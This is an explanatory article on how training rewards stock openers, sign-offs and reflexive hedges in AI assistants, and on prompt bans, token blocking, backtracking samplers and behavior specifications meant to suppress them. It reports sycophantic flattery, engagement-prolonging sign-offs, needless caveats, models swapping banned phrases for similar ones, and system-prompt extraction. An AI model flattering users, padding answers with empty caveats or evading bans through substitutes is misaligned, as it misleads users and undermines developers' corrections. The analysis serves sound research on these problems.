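# Suppressing stock openers, sign-offs and filler in deployed AI assistants

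## What stock phrases are and how training comes to reward them

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one word-fragment at a time. People who read many of these assistants' replies soon notice the same sentences appearing whatever the question was, such as a compliment at the top, a disclaimer in the middle, and an offer of further help at the bottom. Developers try to get rid of these sentences by forbidding them in the instructions that precede a conversation, publishing guidance on how the model should behave, deducting points for listed phrases during training, and changing the human judgments that the training reward is based on.

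Some of these remedies remove the reason the model produces the phrase, while others only stop it from reaching the user. A model that no longer says "Great question!" but is still rewarded for flattery will tend to flatter in other words.

### Three habits and their costs

A stock opener is a formulaic first sentence that praises or affirms the user, such as "Great question!" or "You're absolutely right." *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) pairs a plain answer about the benefits of exercise with a flattering version that begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The opener takes only a second to read. The larger problem is that when an assistant praises every question, users cannot learn from the praise which of their questions were good.

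Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) count "Great job" as warranted for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum and "Great work!" as excessive for an engineer who does the same. They cite psychology research that links excessive praise to self-worth that depends on success and to less resilience after failure. That research is about praise between people, so applying it to a chatbot's first line is an inference. Excessive praise is one form of sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Another is sycophantic agreement, which means endorsing a claim because the user holds it. A model can do either without the other.

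A sign-off is a formulaic last sentence, usually an offer of more help or an unnecessary follow-up question. An example is "Let me know if you'd like me to go deeper on any of this!" after a one-line answer about the boiling point of water. The reader has to work out whether the offer points to something missing from the answer or adds nothing. Some sign-offs are worse than useless because they draw the user into a longer conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, instructs graders to fault any tactic that prolongs the conversation beyond what the user asked for. Its examples include "Try it and let me know!", assurances that the assistant is always there for the user, and cliffhangers that hold back information the assistant could have given at once.

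A reflexive hedge is a caveat added by habit that gives no information about how likely the answer is to be right, such as "Individual results may vary, so consider consulting a professional" below instructions for boiling an egg. A caveat like "The two accounts of this battle give different dates" is not a reflexive hedge, because the reader learns what is in doubt and why.

In practice the two kinds come mixed, and together they are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared the hedges that language models added unprompted with the correctness of their answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so the hedges did carry some signal. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The models' wording scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

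Repetition may also make warnings less effective. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers on AI answers, suggests that people who see the same warning under many kinds of answer may stop noticing it, as web users stop noticing banner advertisements. If so, the caveat about eggs makes people more likely to miss the caveat about drug interactions.

### The training chain

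These habits emerge from a sequence of training stages and don't have to be explicitly programmed. Nathan Lambert explains the stages step by step in *Lecture 1* of his course on training language models from human feedback.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network to predict the next word-fragment in text from the web, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion fragments in total. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", one base model added George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

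The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example answers, written by people or by existing models, and trains the base model to reproduce them. The model then responds to questions with answers. Lambert notes that this stage often teaches the model to repeat specific sequences of words, so it is one way a model can pick up stock phrases. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a comparison of machine-written and human-written text, found the words "testament to" 222 times per million in its English machine-written corpus and 7 times per million in the human reference corpus. The phrase was rare or absent in base models but common in several companies' instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The study suggests that this is because companies train on text from one another's models, which lets a phrase pass from model to model. This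 explanation is plausible, but instruction-tuned models have usually gone through the later stages as well, so comparing them with base models can't show which stage made the phrase common.

Imitation alone would leave a phrase about as common as it was in the examples. The remaining stages can make it much more common.

To build preference data, the developer has the model write two responses to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. The raters were originally people; today many of them are other AI models. From a large collection of such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

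P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives the higher-scoring one a 57% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

This formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones. If raters pick replies with a friendly first line slightly more often, for whatever reason, a friendly first line raises the score. This can happen even if no rater prefers friendly first lines. The friendly replies may happen to be better in other ways, and an imbalance in the data is enough for a reward model to pick up a surface feature.

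The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. A company may add several scores together; in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it takes into account when it chooses reward signals. Left to itself, the algorithm would chase the score into strange territory, so developers also charge the model for drifting away from the version that entered this stage. The quantity that training tries to maximize is then

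average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Many recipes since 2022 have added or swapped stages. One popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from this same objective, so the arithmetic below applies to it too.

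### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The objective has an exact solution. If p0(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, then the best possible trained model gives it with a probability

p(y) proportional to p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller β, which means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, makes the factor grow faster.

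Suppose a stock opener appears in 10% of the starting model's replies and adds 0.3 to the reward, with β at 0.1 and everything else about the replies equal. The factor is exp(0.3/0.1) = exp(3), or about 20, for replies with the opener and 1 for replies without it. The odds of the opener therefore rise from 1:9 to about 20:9, so it appears in about 69% of replies.

That bonus of 0.3 reflects a preference for the opener so slight that few raters would notice it in themselves. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it means that between two otherwise equal replies, raters choose the one with the opener 57 times in 100, or at odds of 1.35 to 1. Training at β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives the factor of 20.

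The result depends heavily on the price of drift. With the same bonus and the same starting share, the opener ends up at these levels:

| β | Share of replies with the opener after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

Raising β to remove one stock sentence also holds back everything else the model learns from the reward, including the accuracy and clarity that the developer wanted.

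This is an idealized model, and the figures of 0.3 and 0.1 are illustrative. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same exponential formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (their β is the inverse of the one here) and acknowledge that it assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum. Real training falls short of both. The worked example also assumes that the opener earns the same bonus everywhere, but it might please raters under a personal question and annoy them under a technical one. The share of praise also depends on more than the average bonus. Because the weighting is exponential, a few very high-scoring replies that happen to begin with praise can raise that share even where the typical opener earns nothing.

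The direction of the effect has some experimental support. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users' false beliefs rather than openers, but their central theorem covers any measurable feature of a reply. For each prompt, they produced 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write new answers to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates rose, agreement became more common on the prompts where the scores favored it and rarer on the others. This tests selection among finished answers, which is simpler than reinforcement learning, but a model they examined also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

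Practitioners would call this pattern over-optimization. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized model also scores well on new examples, but the reward model's score is only a proxy for what users want. In *Lecture 9* of the course, Lambert lists "Certainly!", "As an AI language model…", hedging and excessive apologies as signs of over-optimization in early chat models. The list is an experienced developer's interpretation rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it is consistent with this explanation.

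### Symptoms, incentives and the places to intervene

A symptom-level remedy makes a phrase less frequent but leaves in place whatever rewarded it. An incentive-level remedy removes or reverses that reward.

Suppose that 10% of the starting model's replies open with "Great question!", that another 2% praise the user in words that aren't on any list, and that both kinds of praise earn an extra 0.3 in reward. Under the formula, training at β = 0.1 raises praise to about 73% of replies, including 12% with unlisted praise. If the developer then deducts 0.6 whenever "Great question!" appears, that phrase falls to 0.4% of replies, but unlisted praise rises to 31%. Total praise still falls by more than half. If the developer had instead removed the raters' preference for praise, both kinds would have returned to their starting shares, 12% in all, because the starting model had already learned some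 praise from its example answers. Getting below 12% requires a reward that penalizes praise.

Developers can intervene at five places, listed here from the finished product back toward the source:

- The running model. A system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before the conversation, can forbid a phrase, and software can block particular words. Neither changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, so whatever training rewarded is still there. The attraction is speed: when an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, OpenAI changed the system prompt within days, as a stopgap before it withdrew the update.
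- Written guidance. A behavior specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave; in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company describes its own as a "formal framework for model behavior". A document by itself changes no probabilities. It may reach the model as text in a prompt or as the standard by which raters judge replies, and only the second route alters what pays.
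- The training reward. The developer can subtract points for a listed phrase, as in the example above, or for a whole kind of behavior.
- The preference data. Counterfactual data augmentation adds pairs in which someone has rewritten a response to include the unwanted feature and marked that version as the worse one. The reward model then learns that the feature costs points.
- The source of the approval signal. Somebody's judgment has to count as approval, whether it comes from a paid rater, another model or a user pressing a thumbs-up button.

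Changes to the training reward are hard to classify as treating the symptom or the cause. Deducting reward for one phrase treats the symptom, because flattery is still rewarded. To cancel that incentive, the deduction would have to apply to flattery in every form, which requires a way to detect it all. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the preference data but argue that removing human bias there is often infeasible, and they derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the opener example, the same reasoning gives a deduction of exactly 0.3 on every opener, listed or not, which returns the share to 10%. Their proposal depends on a reliable detector, and they warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that a model trained against it may exploit its errors.

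Correcting the preference data avoids the need for a detector during reinforcement learning, but it only changes the rewards that come from that data. OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favor more agreeable responses. Even if a developer corrected every pair its paid raters had judged, that signal could still reward praise.

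## Bans applied while the model runs: system prompts and blocked words

A developer can add or remove a ban without retraining the model. The ban can be an instruction in the system prompt or a block that software applies to certain words as the model writes.

### How an instruction changes the next word

Engineers use the word "token" for each word-fragment that a language model writes. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word is several. Before each new token, the model processes all the text so far, beginning with the system prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

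P(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

A ban in the system prompt is more text at the start of the sequence. The training data contains many instructions followed by text that complies with them, so an instruction against praising the question lowers the scores of words that begin such praise. Suppose a model with no system prompt opens 60% of its replies with "Great question!", which is odds of 3 to 2. If the instruction lowers the score of the opening word by 4, the odds shrink by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and the phrase opens 2.7% of replies.

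These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The instruction lowers the phrase's probability, but not to zero, so someone who reads 30 replies still has a 56% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if the developer deletes the instruction, the phrase returns to 60% of replies.

A ban on praise in the Claude app's system prompt does not carry over to products that other companies build on the Claude API. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic's index page for the prompts it publishes, updates to those prompts do not apply to the API. Simon Willison (2025) gives an example of the difference in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4 names the exact model, but when Willison asked "what model are you?" over the API, where that prompt is absent, the model replied only that it was Claude,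 made by Anthropic.

Anthropic has found the same kind of gap in safety tests. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on the model's pre-release tests, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt included safety instructions, than over the API without a system prompt.

### Anthropic's published bans, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic publishes many of its chat prompts, so outsiders can follow its bans from model to model.

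| Claude model and date of prompt | Ban on stock wording |
|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet, July 2024 | Filler affirmations such as "Certainly!" and "Of course!" |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Opening a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | The same line |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, autumn 2025 | Neither of these |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
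| Opus 4.7, 2026 | Those three words no longer listed |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | The same three words again, with a reason |
| Opus 5, October and November 2026 | The three words, plus "worth noting", "honest caveat" and several sentence patterns |

The 2024 line in Anthropic's system prompt listed five sample openers to avoid and forbade Claude to begin a reply with "Certainly" in any way. The 2025 line covered a whole category by adding "any other positive adjective" after examples such as "fascinating" and "profound", so a model that follows it can't just switch from "good" to "splendid".

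The 2025 line still covered only praise of a question, idea or observation at the start of a reply. It didn't cover a compliment in the second paragraph, and it arguably didn't cover "You're absolutely right", which praises the user.

In the prompt for Opus 4.1, Anthropic combined the ban on opening adjectives with broader instructions against sycophantic agreement, which the ban doesn't address. Anthropic told Claude to evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing with them, and to give accurate feedback even when the person might not like it. The prompt also required a stock sign-off. After declining to help someone whose intentions seemed questionable, Claude was to ask whether it could help with anything else.

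By the autumn of 2025, the published prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 no longer included the flattery line or either of the broader instructions. Anthropic still told Claude to try to avoid asking more than one question per response, a milder rule that can affect sign-offs.

The 2026 bans target words such as "honestly", which speakers use to vouch for themselves rather than to flatter the user. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page with three dated versions of one model's prompt, justifies the ban on the grounds that Claude is honest by default and the modifiers "come off as disingenuous." An independent history by jsynowiec, *evolution of claude system prompts*, interprets an earlier version of the rule as part of an effort to make Claude seem less human. Anthropic's stated reason is about credibility and doesn't directly support that interpretation.

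In October 2026 Anthropic added a paragraph on plain writing to the Opus 5 prompt. It bans "worth noting" and "honest caveat" along with patterns such as "not X, but Y" and asides set off by em-dashes. Bans on patterns are harder to state and check than bans on words, because a sentence can contrast two things without being a cliché.

Anthropic has been less consistent about sign-offs and caveats. All three versions of the Opus 5 prompt direct Claude not to try to elicit another turn from a user who is ready to stop. But according to an automated comparison of the prompts for two other models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out or inviting them to continue the conversation. The Opus 5 prompt calls for caveats to be brief, but it requires one on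 legal and financial questions, where Claude must note that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor.

### Are these lines temporary fixes?

Drew Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, compared the system prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and concluded that many of the lines are hotfixes, or temporary fixes. In his account, Anthropic notices a fault after training, patches it in the prompt, trains the next model to avoid it, and then deletes the patch.

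His evidence is a set of instructions in the 3.7 prompt that are missing from the Claude 4 prompt. One told Claude to number each letter when counting letters in a word, and another told it to quote the conditions of a classic puzzle before answering, in case someone had altered them. Breunig found that Claude 4 could count the letters in "strawberry" without the instruction, and he inferred that reinforcement learning had "almost certainly" fixed the faults these instructions addressed. He attributes the new line against flattery to the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, which he thinks came too late for Anthropic to train against the same behavior in Claude 4.

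In similar tests by Willison, Claude Sonnet 4 counted the letters correctly both in the app and over the API, which suggests that the ability was in the weights. But it failed an altered riddle in both settings. The riddle states that a surgeon is the boy's father, and the model answered that the boy must have two fathers. Even after Willison put the old puzzle instruction back into the prompt, the model couldn't solve the riddle without much more prodding.

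So Anthropic had deleted at least one instruction while the fault it addressed remained. A developer may delete a line because training has made it unnecessary, because it doesn't work, or because it isn't worth the space. Breunig puts the full Claude 4 prompt, including its long tool instructions, at about 23,000 tokens, more than 11% of the text the model could take in at once.

Anthropic dropped its ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, then restored it in the prompt for Opus 5. When the ban disappeared, Willison supposed that the new model no longer had the habit. This would fit Breunig's hotfix account, but the ban's return also complicates that account. The prompts alone don't show why it returned. Training may have removed the habit from Opus 4.7 and a later round may have brought it back, as one would expect if the reward still favored such words. It is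 also possible that the habit never went away and Anthropic restored a useful line.

Anthropic has not confirmed the hotfix account for the flattery line. In its release notes, it marks changes in bold and describes them only as periodic updates to improve Claude's responses. It comes closest on a different problem, in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. There, Anthropic acknowledges that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had "largely dealt with" this and some child-safety problems. This confirms the first half of Breunig's cycle, the patch in the prompt, but doesn't show that Anthropic later trained the fault away and deleted the patch.

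A line deleted from the prompt on Anthropic's website may remain in a version that users never see. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps other versions private. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, he got back detailed rules that were not in the published prompt, along with a claim that they came from a separate block of instructions.

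### Bans by other developers

In 2025, Meta published a suggested system prompt for Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download and run. The prompt bans moralizing filler, including phrases such as "it's important to", "it's crucial to" and "Remember…". According to Meta's documentation, a system prompt can reduce "preachy" stock language. Companies that run the model on their own machines decide whether to use the suggested prompt, and without it the model keeps whatever habits it learned in training.

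In August 2025, several users circulated what they presented as the ChatGPT system prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5, extracted by persuading the model to repeat it. The text forbids closing offers and lists phrases such as "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". It also includes an instruction to carry out the next step if that step is obvious. This removes the need for some sign-offs, since an assistant that offers to write three examples could often have written them already.

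*claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial comparison that a user uploaded to Diffchecker, includes an instruction not to end a reply by offering to "dig into" something the user has already asked for. Under this instruction, the model must do the search immediately, but it may still offer to look into something new.

Extracted prompts are not fully reliable, because a model can invent text when someone asks it to reveal its instructions, but they can still be useful. The leaked Claude 4 prompt that Willison examined began with the same material as Anthropic's official version and continued with tool instructions that Anthropic hadn't published.

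OpenAI has also used prompt bans in narrower cases, including a stopgap during the GPT-4o rollback and a later instruction telling Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins.

### Where instructions fail

None of the developers above published a count of how often its ban worked, but general tests of instruction-following give a rough guide. For *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a list of forbidden words. GPT-4 followed about 84% of the individual instructions, and it followed every instruction in about 77% of the prompts. These results are for a 2023 model and are averaged over 25 kinds of instruction, so they can't give a rate for bans in current models. They do show that a model is less likely to follow all the rules in a prompt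 than any one of them, and every prompt described above contains several.

Instructions in a system prompt also weaken as a conversation gets longer. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having two chatbots with system prompts talk to each other and measuring whether each still followed its instructions. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly within eight rounds. The paper traces part of the drift to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. As the conversation grows, the system prompt receives a smaller share of the total weight. In the earlier example, if a long conversation halved the effect of the ban, so that it lowered the score by 2 instead of 4, "Great question!" would appear in 17% of replies instead of 2.7%.

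Both of those models are old, but Anthropic still plans for the problem. In its 2025 prompts, Anthropic warned that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations" and described a reminder that the company attaches to the end of a user's message, right before the reply it is meant to influence. The Opus 5 prompt describes a reminder with the same purpose.

Another risk of forbidding a phrase by name is that the model may repeat it, because models often reuse wording from their prompts. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 included a sample exchange in which a parent requests a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the recommended reply declines to draw Sonic and proposes a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request to the model, it returned the axolotl suggestion almost word for word. It also added a closing offer to put in the boy's name or change the colors,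 which wasn't in the sample reply.

This is one trial with an example that Anthropic wanted the model to imitate, so it is weak evidence about phrases the model is told to avoid. It is still a reason to check the prompt's own style. The November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 forbids asides set off by em-dashes but contains several, including one in the section on politicians. It also forbids "genuinely" but uses the phrase "genuine curiosity" in another instruction. Whether these slips weaken the bans is unknown, but a developer could test this by rewriting the prompt without them and counting how often the banned wording and punctuation appear in the model's responses.

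Training can teach avoidance more reliably than a prompt, at least in smaller models. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) studied instructions to avoid one subject and discuss another instead. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs of replies, one mentioning the forbidden subject and one revised to avoid it. The trained model did significantly better than the standard Llama 2 chat model and a prompted baseline, and about as well as GPT-4. The experiment tested only avoidance of subjects, which are easier to recognize than a flattering tone.

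The remaining weakness is substitution, in which a model avoids a banned word but uses a similar one instead. This may have happened with Opus 5. The July version of its prompt bans "honestly", and by October Anthropic had also banned "honest caveat". The second phrase may have become more common because the first was banned, or it may have been common all along and Anthropic only banned it later. Telling which would require counting both phrases with and without the July ban.

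### Blocking tokens

Software can enforce a ban more strictly than an instruction can, by subtracting a number from an unwanted token's score just before the draw. OpenAI has offered this in its API as a setting called logit bias, which lets a customer adjust a token's score by −100 to 100. By the formula above, subtracting 100 divides the token's odds by exp(100), a number with 44 digits, so the token effectively never appears. Unlike an instruction, the block doesn't weaken as the conversation goes on.

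The software blocks a token wherever it appears, regardless of meaning. Blocking "Great" to stop "Great question!" also prevents the model from writing "Great Britain" or "Great Barrier Reef", and blocking "question" would be worse. The problem grows with rarer words, which the model assembles from pieces. If "tapestry" begins with the token "tap", banning that token also blocks "tap" in "water tap". The same word can also have several tokens, depending on whether it has a capital letter or a space in front of it, and if the developer misses one, the model can still write the word.

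Blocking also redistributes probability without regard to what the developer wanted. Suppose a model's replies begin as follows:

| First word | Before the block | After blocking "Great" |
|---|---|---|
| "Great", beginning praise | 60% | 0% |
| "Excellent", beginning praise | 15% | 37.5% |
| "What", as in "What a thoughtful question!" | 5% | 12.5% |
| The first word of a direct answer | 20% | 50% |

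The formula divides the missing 60% among the remaining words in proportion to their existing shares. Praise falls from 80% of replies to 50%, and "Excellent" becomes two and a half times as common. A system prompt that bans every positive adjective would reduce all three kinds of praise if the model followed it.

Some software can block a sequence instead of a single token. It lets the model write "Great" and blocks "question" only if that word would come next, so the model can still write "Great Britain". But when the block applies at the start of a reply, the model has already written "Great", and the opening is likely to become "Great point" or "Great to hear from you!" Changing the opening properly requires going back and replacing "Great" itself.

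### Backing up and rewriting

In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues describe a system they built to do this. Slop is their term for the repetitive phrases that make machine-written text easy to recognize. Some of the patterns they found were more than 1,000 times as common in language model output as in human writing.

Their sampler, the software that chooses each token, works in these steps:

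1. The model writes normally while the software checks the text against a list of unwanted words and phrases.
2. When a complete listed phrase appears, the software returns to the position where the phrase began.
3. It lowers the probability of the token that started the phrase, at that position only.
4. The model writes on from there, and the software resumes checking.

The sampler acts only on a complete match, so a ban on "Great question!" doesn't affect "Great Britain". When the model writes the banned phrase, it has to choose the first word again. The developer can also make the ban partial, so that a phrase becomes rarer but still appears where the model gives it a very high probability. This suits phrases that are tiresome only because they occur so often.

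Paech and colleagues report that the sampler could suppress more than 8,000 patterns while maintaining the quality of the writing, but that blocking individual tokens made the output unusable at 2,000.

This method slows responses because the model has to rewrite every passage that the sampler rejects. A chat app also has to hold back the latest words until the software has confirmed that they aren't part of a listed phrase. The developer needs control over how the model chooses its tokens, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

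Backtracking also does not prevent the model from substituting a similar phrase. After the sampler rejects "Great question!", the most probable alternative may well be "Excellent question!" The developer can add that phrase too, and a list of 8,000 entries has room for many others, but it cannot cover praise tailored to the details of a user's message, because such praise has no fixed wording.

Paech and colleagues also developed a way to train the bans into the model, so that the sampler does not have to run permanently. An automated comparison of the model's writing with a human baseline first identifies the phrases that the model overuses. The sampler then generates training data by recording three things each time it backs up: the text so far, the token that would have started an unwanted phrase, and some plausible alternative tokens.

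The training method, final token preference optimization, uses these records to adjust the model's scores at that position. It raises the alternatives' scores relative to the unwanted token's until they are higher by a set margin, and it penalizes changes to the scores of other tokens. Direct preference optimization usually trains on pairs of whole replies, so even when two replies differ by only one phrase, training can also change the probabilities of the surrounding text.

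In the experiments, the single-token method reduced the listed patterns by 90%. The models did at least as well as before on tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing. Direct preference optimization suppressed fewer of the patterns, noticeably worsened the writing and narrowed its vocabulary.

The trained ban is in the weights, so unlike a system prompt, it also works over the API. But the training still starts from a list of phrases and leaves the reward model unchanged, so a later round of reinforcement learning could bring the praise back.

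## Written guidance on flattery and filler, and how it reaches the model

A developer can use a behavior specification to explain to a model what is wrong with certain phrases. A list of the phrases lacks that explanation, even if the developer trains the list into the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a specification that covers flattery and empty caveats. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, who need a shared text to argue over when they disagree about what the model should do, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude.

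### OpenAI's Model Spec

The February 12, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* already contained guidance against sycophancy. The Decoder quoted a passage saying that OpenAI wants its models to be a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas, not "a sponge that doles out praise." The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) still uses the sounding board comparison and describes an assistant that is "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user".

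OpenAI asks for plain answers, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. In one example, the user asks "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" The approved answer is "Yes, of course they should!" and the rejected one starts by calling this a complex question with many perspectives. But the Spec's rule against lying requires the assistant to clarify uncertainty where needed, so a model can't comply by dropping every caveat.

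OpenAI's examples treat disclaimers in a similar way. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer mentions the millions of deaths in its first sentence and then makes the argument. The rejected answer cites the same facts as grounds for refusing. The first version of the Spec, in 2024, advised against "uninformative or redundant text" because it wastes the reader's time and the developer's money. The October 2025 version calls for a closing offer when the side effects of the assistant's advice or actions would take long to list. The assistant should give the main points first and offer the details on request.

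Every rule in the Spec has an authority level, which determines how easily someone can override it. Rules on tone and style are guidelines, which context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override the rules on truthfulness and objectivity. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the February 2025 rule against sycophancy at this stricter level. So the model shouldn't give false praise just because a user seems fragile, but it can act as a cheerleader if the user explicitly asks. A stock opener like "Great question!" is hard to classify because it is both a judgment of the question and a matter of tone.

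In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company summarizes four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. None of the summaries mentions a change to the sycophancy rule itself, but several changes are close to it:

- In September 2025 OpenAI expanded its guidance on the default personality. It also added a section called "No other objectives", in which it commits itself to optimizing responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time in the app that does the user no good.
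- In October 2025 it added a section against language that fosters emotional reliance. One rejected reply to a lonely user includes "You know I'm always here for you".
- In August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is where sycophantic agreement often begins, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Some of the approved answers contain stock phrases. In the October 2025 version, one opens with "Good question!" when a user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica. Another compares shelters with dog breeders and ends "Would you like more information on either?" A third reassures a user about celebrating Independence Day and ends by asking about special plans. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate other points, such as balance, and a friendly question may suit a chat. But OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that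 a secondary aim of the examples is to show the tone and style it wants. Anyone who modeled training answers on these three would copy the stock phrases too.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude "should not be sycophantic, it should not flatter", and that Claude should not try to maximize engagement or reliance. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person is, someone people return to because they benefit and not because they feel compelled. That standard covers cliffhangers and needless follow-up questions, though it doesn't name them.

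Anthropic lists "adding needless caveats" among the familiar failures of an over-cautious assistant, along with lecturing when nobody asked. It also asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence, so Claude has to distinguish useful caveats from empty ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ slightly on white lies. OpenAI asks its assistant to be courteous but to avoid white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest. Anthropic rules out all white lies, including polite ones about an unwelcome gift. Claude may choose what to emphasize and put bad news kindly, which Anthropic calls being "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". If a user shares a weak poem, Claude could therefore begin with its one good line, but it shouldn't call the poem good.

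### A rule or a reason

"Never open with praise" is a rule. "Praise only when it is informative" gives the model a reason and leaves the decision to it.

The rule is much easier to check. A reviewer only has to read the first sentence of each reply, and two people with different tastes in tone will usually agree on whether a reply broke the rule. OpenAI makes a broader case for explicit guidance. It wants one reader to be able to write an answer from the text and another to be able to tell whether that answer follows it, and it calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". Explicit rules also help a model that isn't capable enough to derive the right behavior from a principle, or that lacks enough information about the user's situation. Such rules can become obsolete. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but OpenAI says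 its models now learn this through reinforcement learning.

The rule against opening with praise forbids some useful sentences and permits some useless ones. Suppose a student notices that a textbook proof divides by zero. The rule forbids opening with "You've found a real error: step 3 fails when x = 1", even though that sentence gives the student important information. It would permit "What a sharp eye you have!" in the second paragraph of an answer about the boiling point of water. A model that had learned the reason for the rule would get both cases right, and would also handle compliments that no developer has thought to list.

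Anthropic also worries that training Claude on a narrow rule may teach it more than the rule. The constitution gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might also learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The example is closely relevant here because that recommendation is a classic reflexive hedge. Anthropic is predicting how training generalizes, and the constitution gives no experimental evidence for the prediction.

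A reason for avoiding empty praise is hard to enforce because nearly any compliment can pass as informative in a single reply. A model that looks for some merit in a question will find it. The failure only becomes visible over many replies. If an assistant praises 95% of good questions and 90% of poor ones, a user who thought their question equally likely to be good or poor learns almost nothing from the praise, because the chance that it was good rises only from 50% to 51%. If the assistant praises 40% of good questions and 5% of poor ones, the chance rises to 89%. A developer could measure this, but only after someone had rated the questions independently, which takes much more work than searching for "Great question!"

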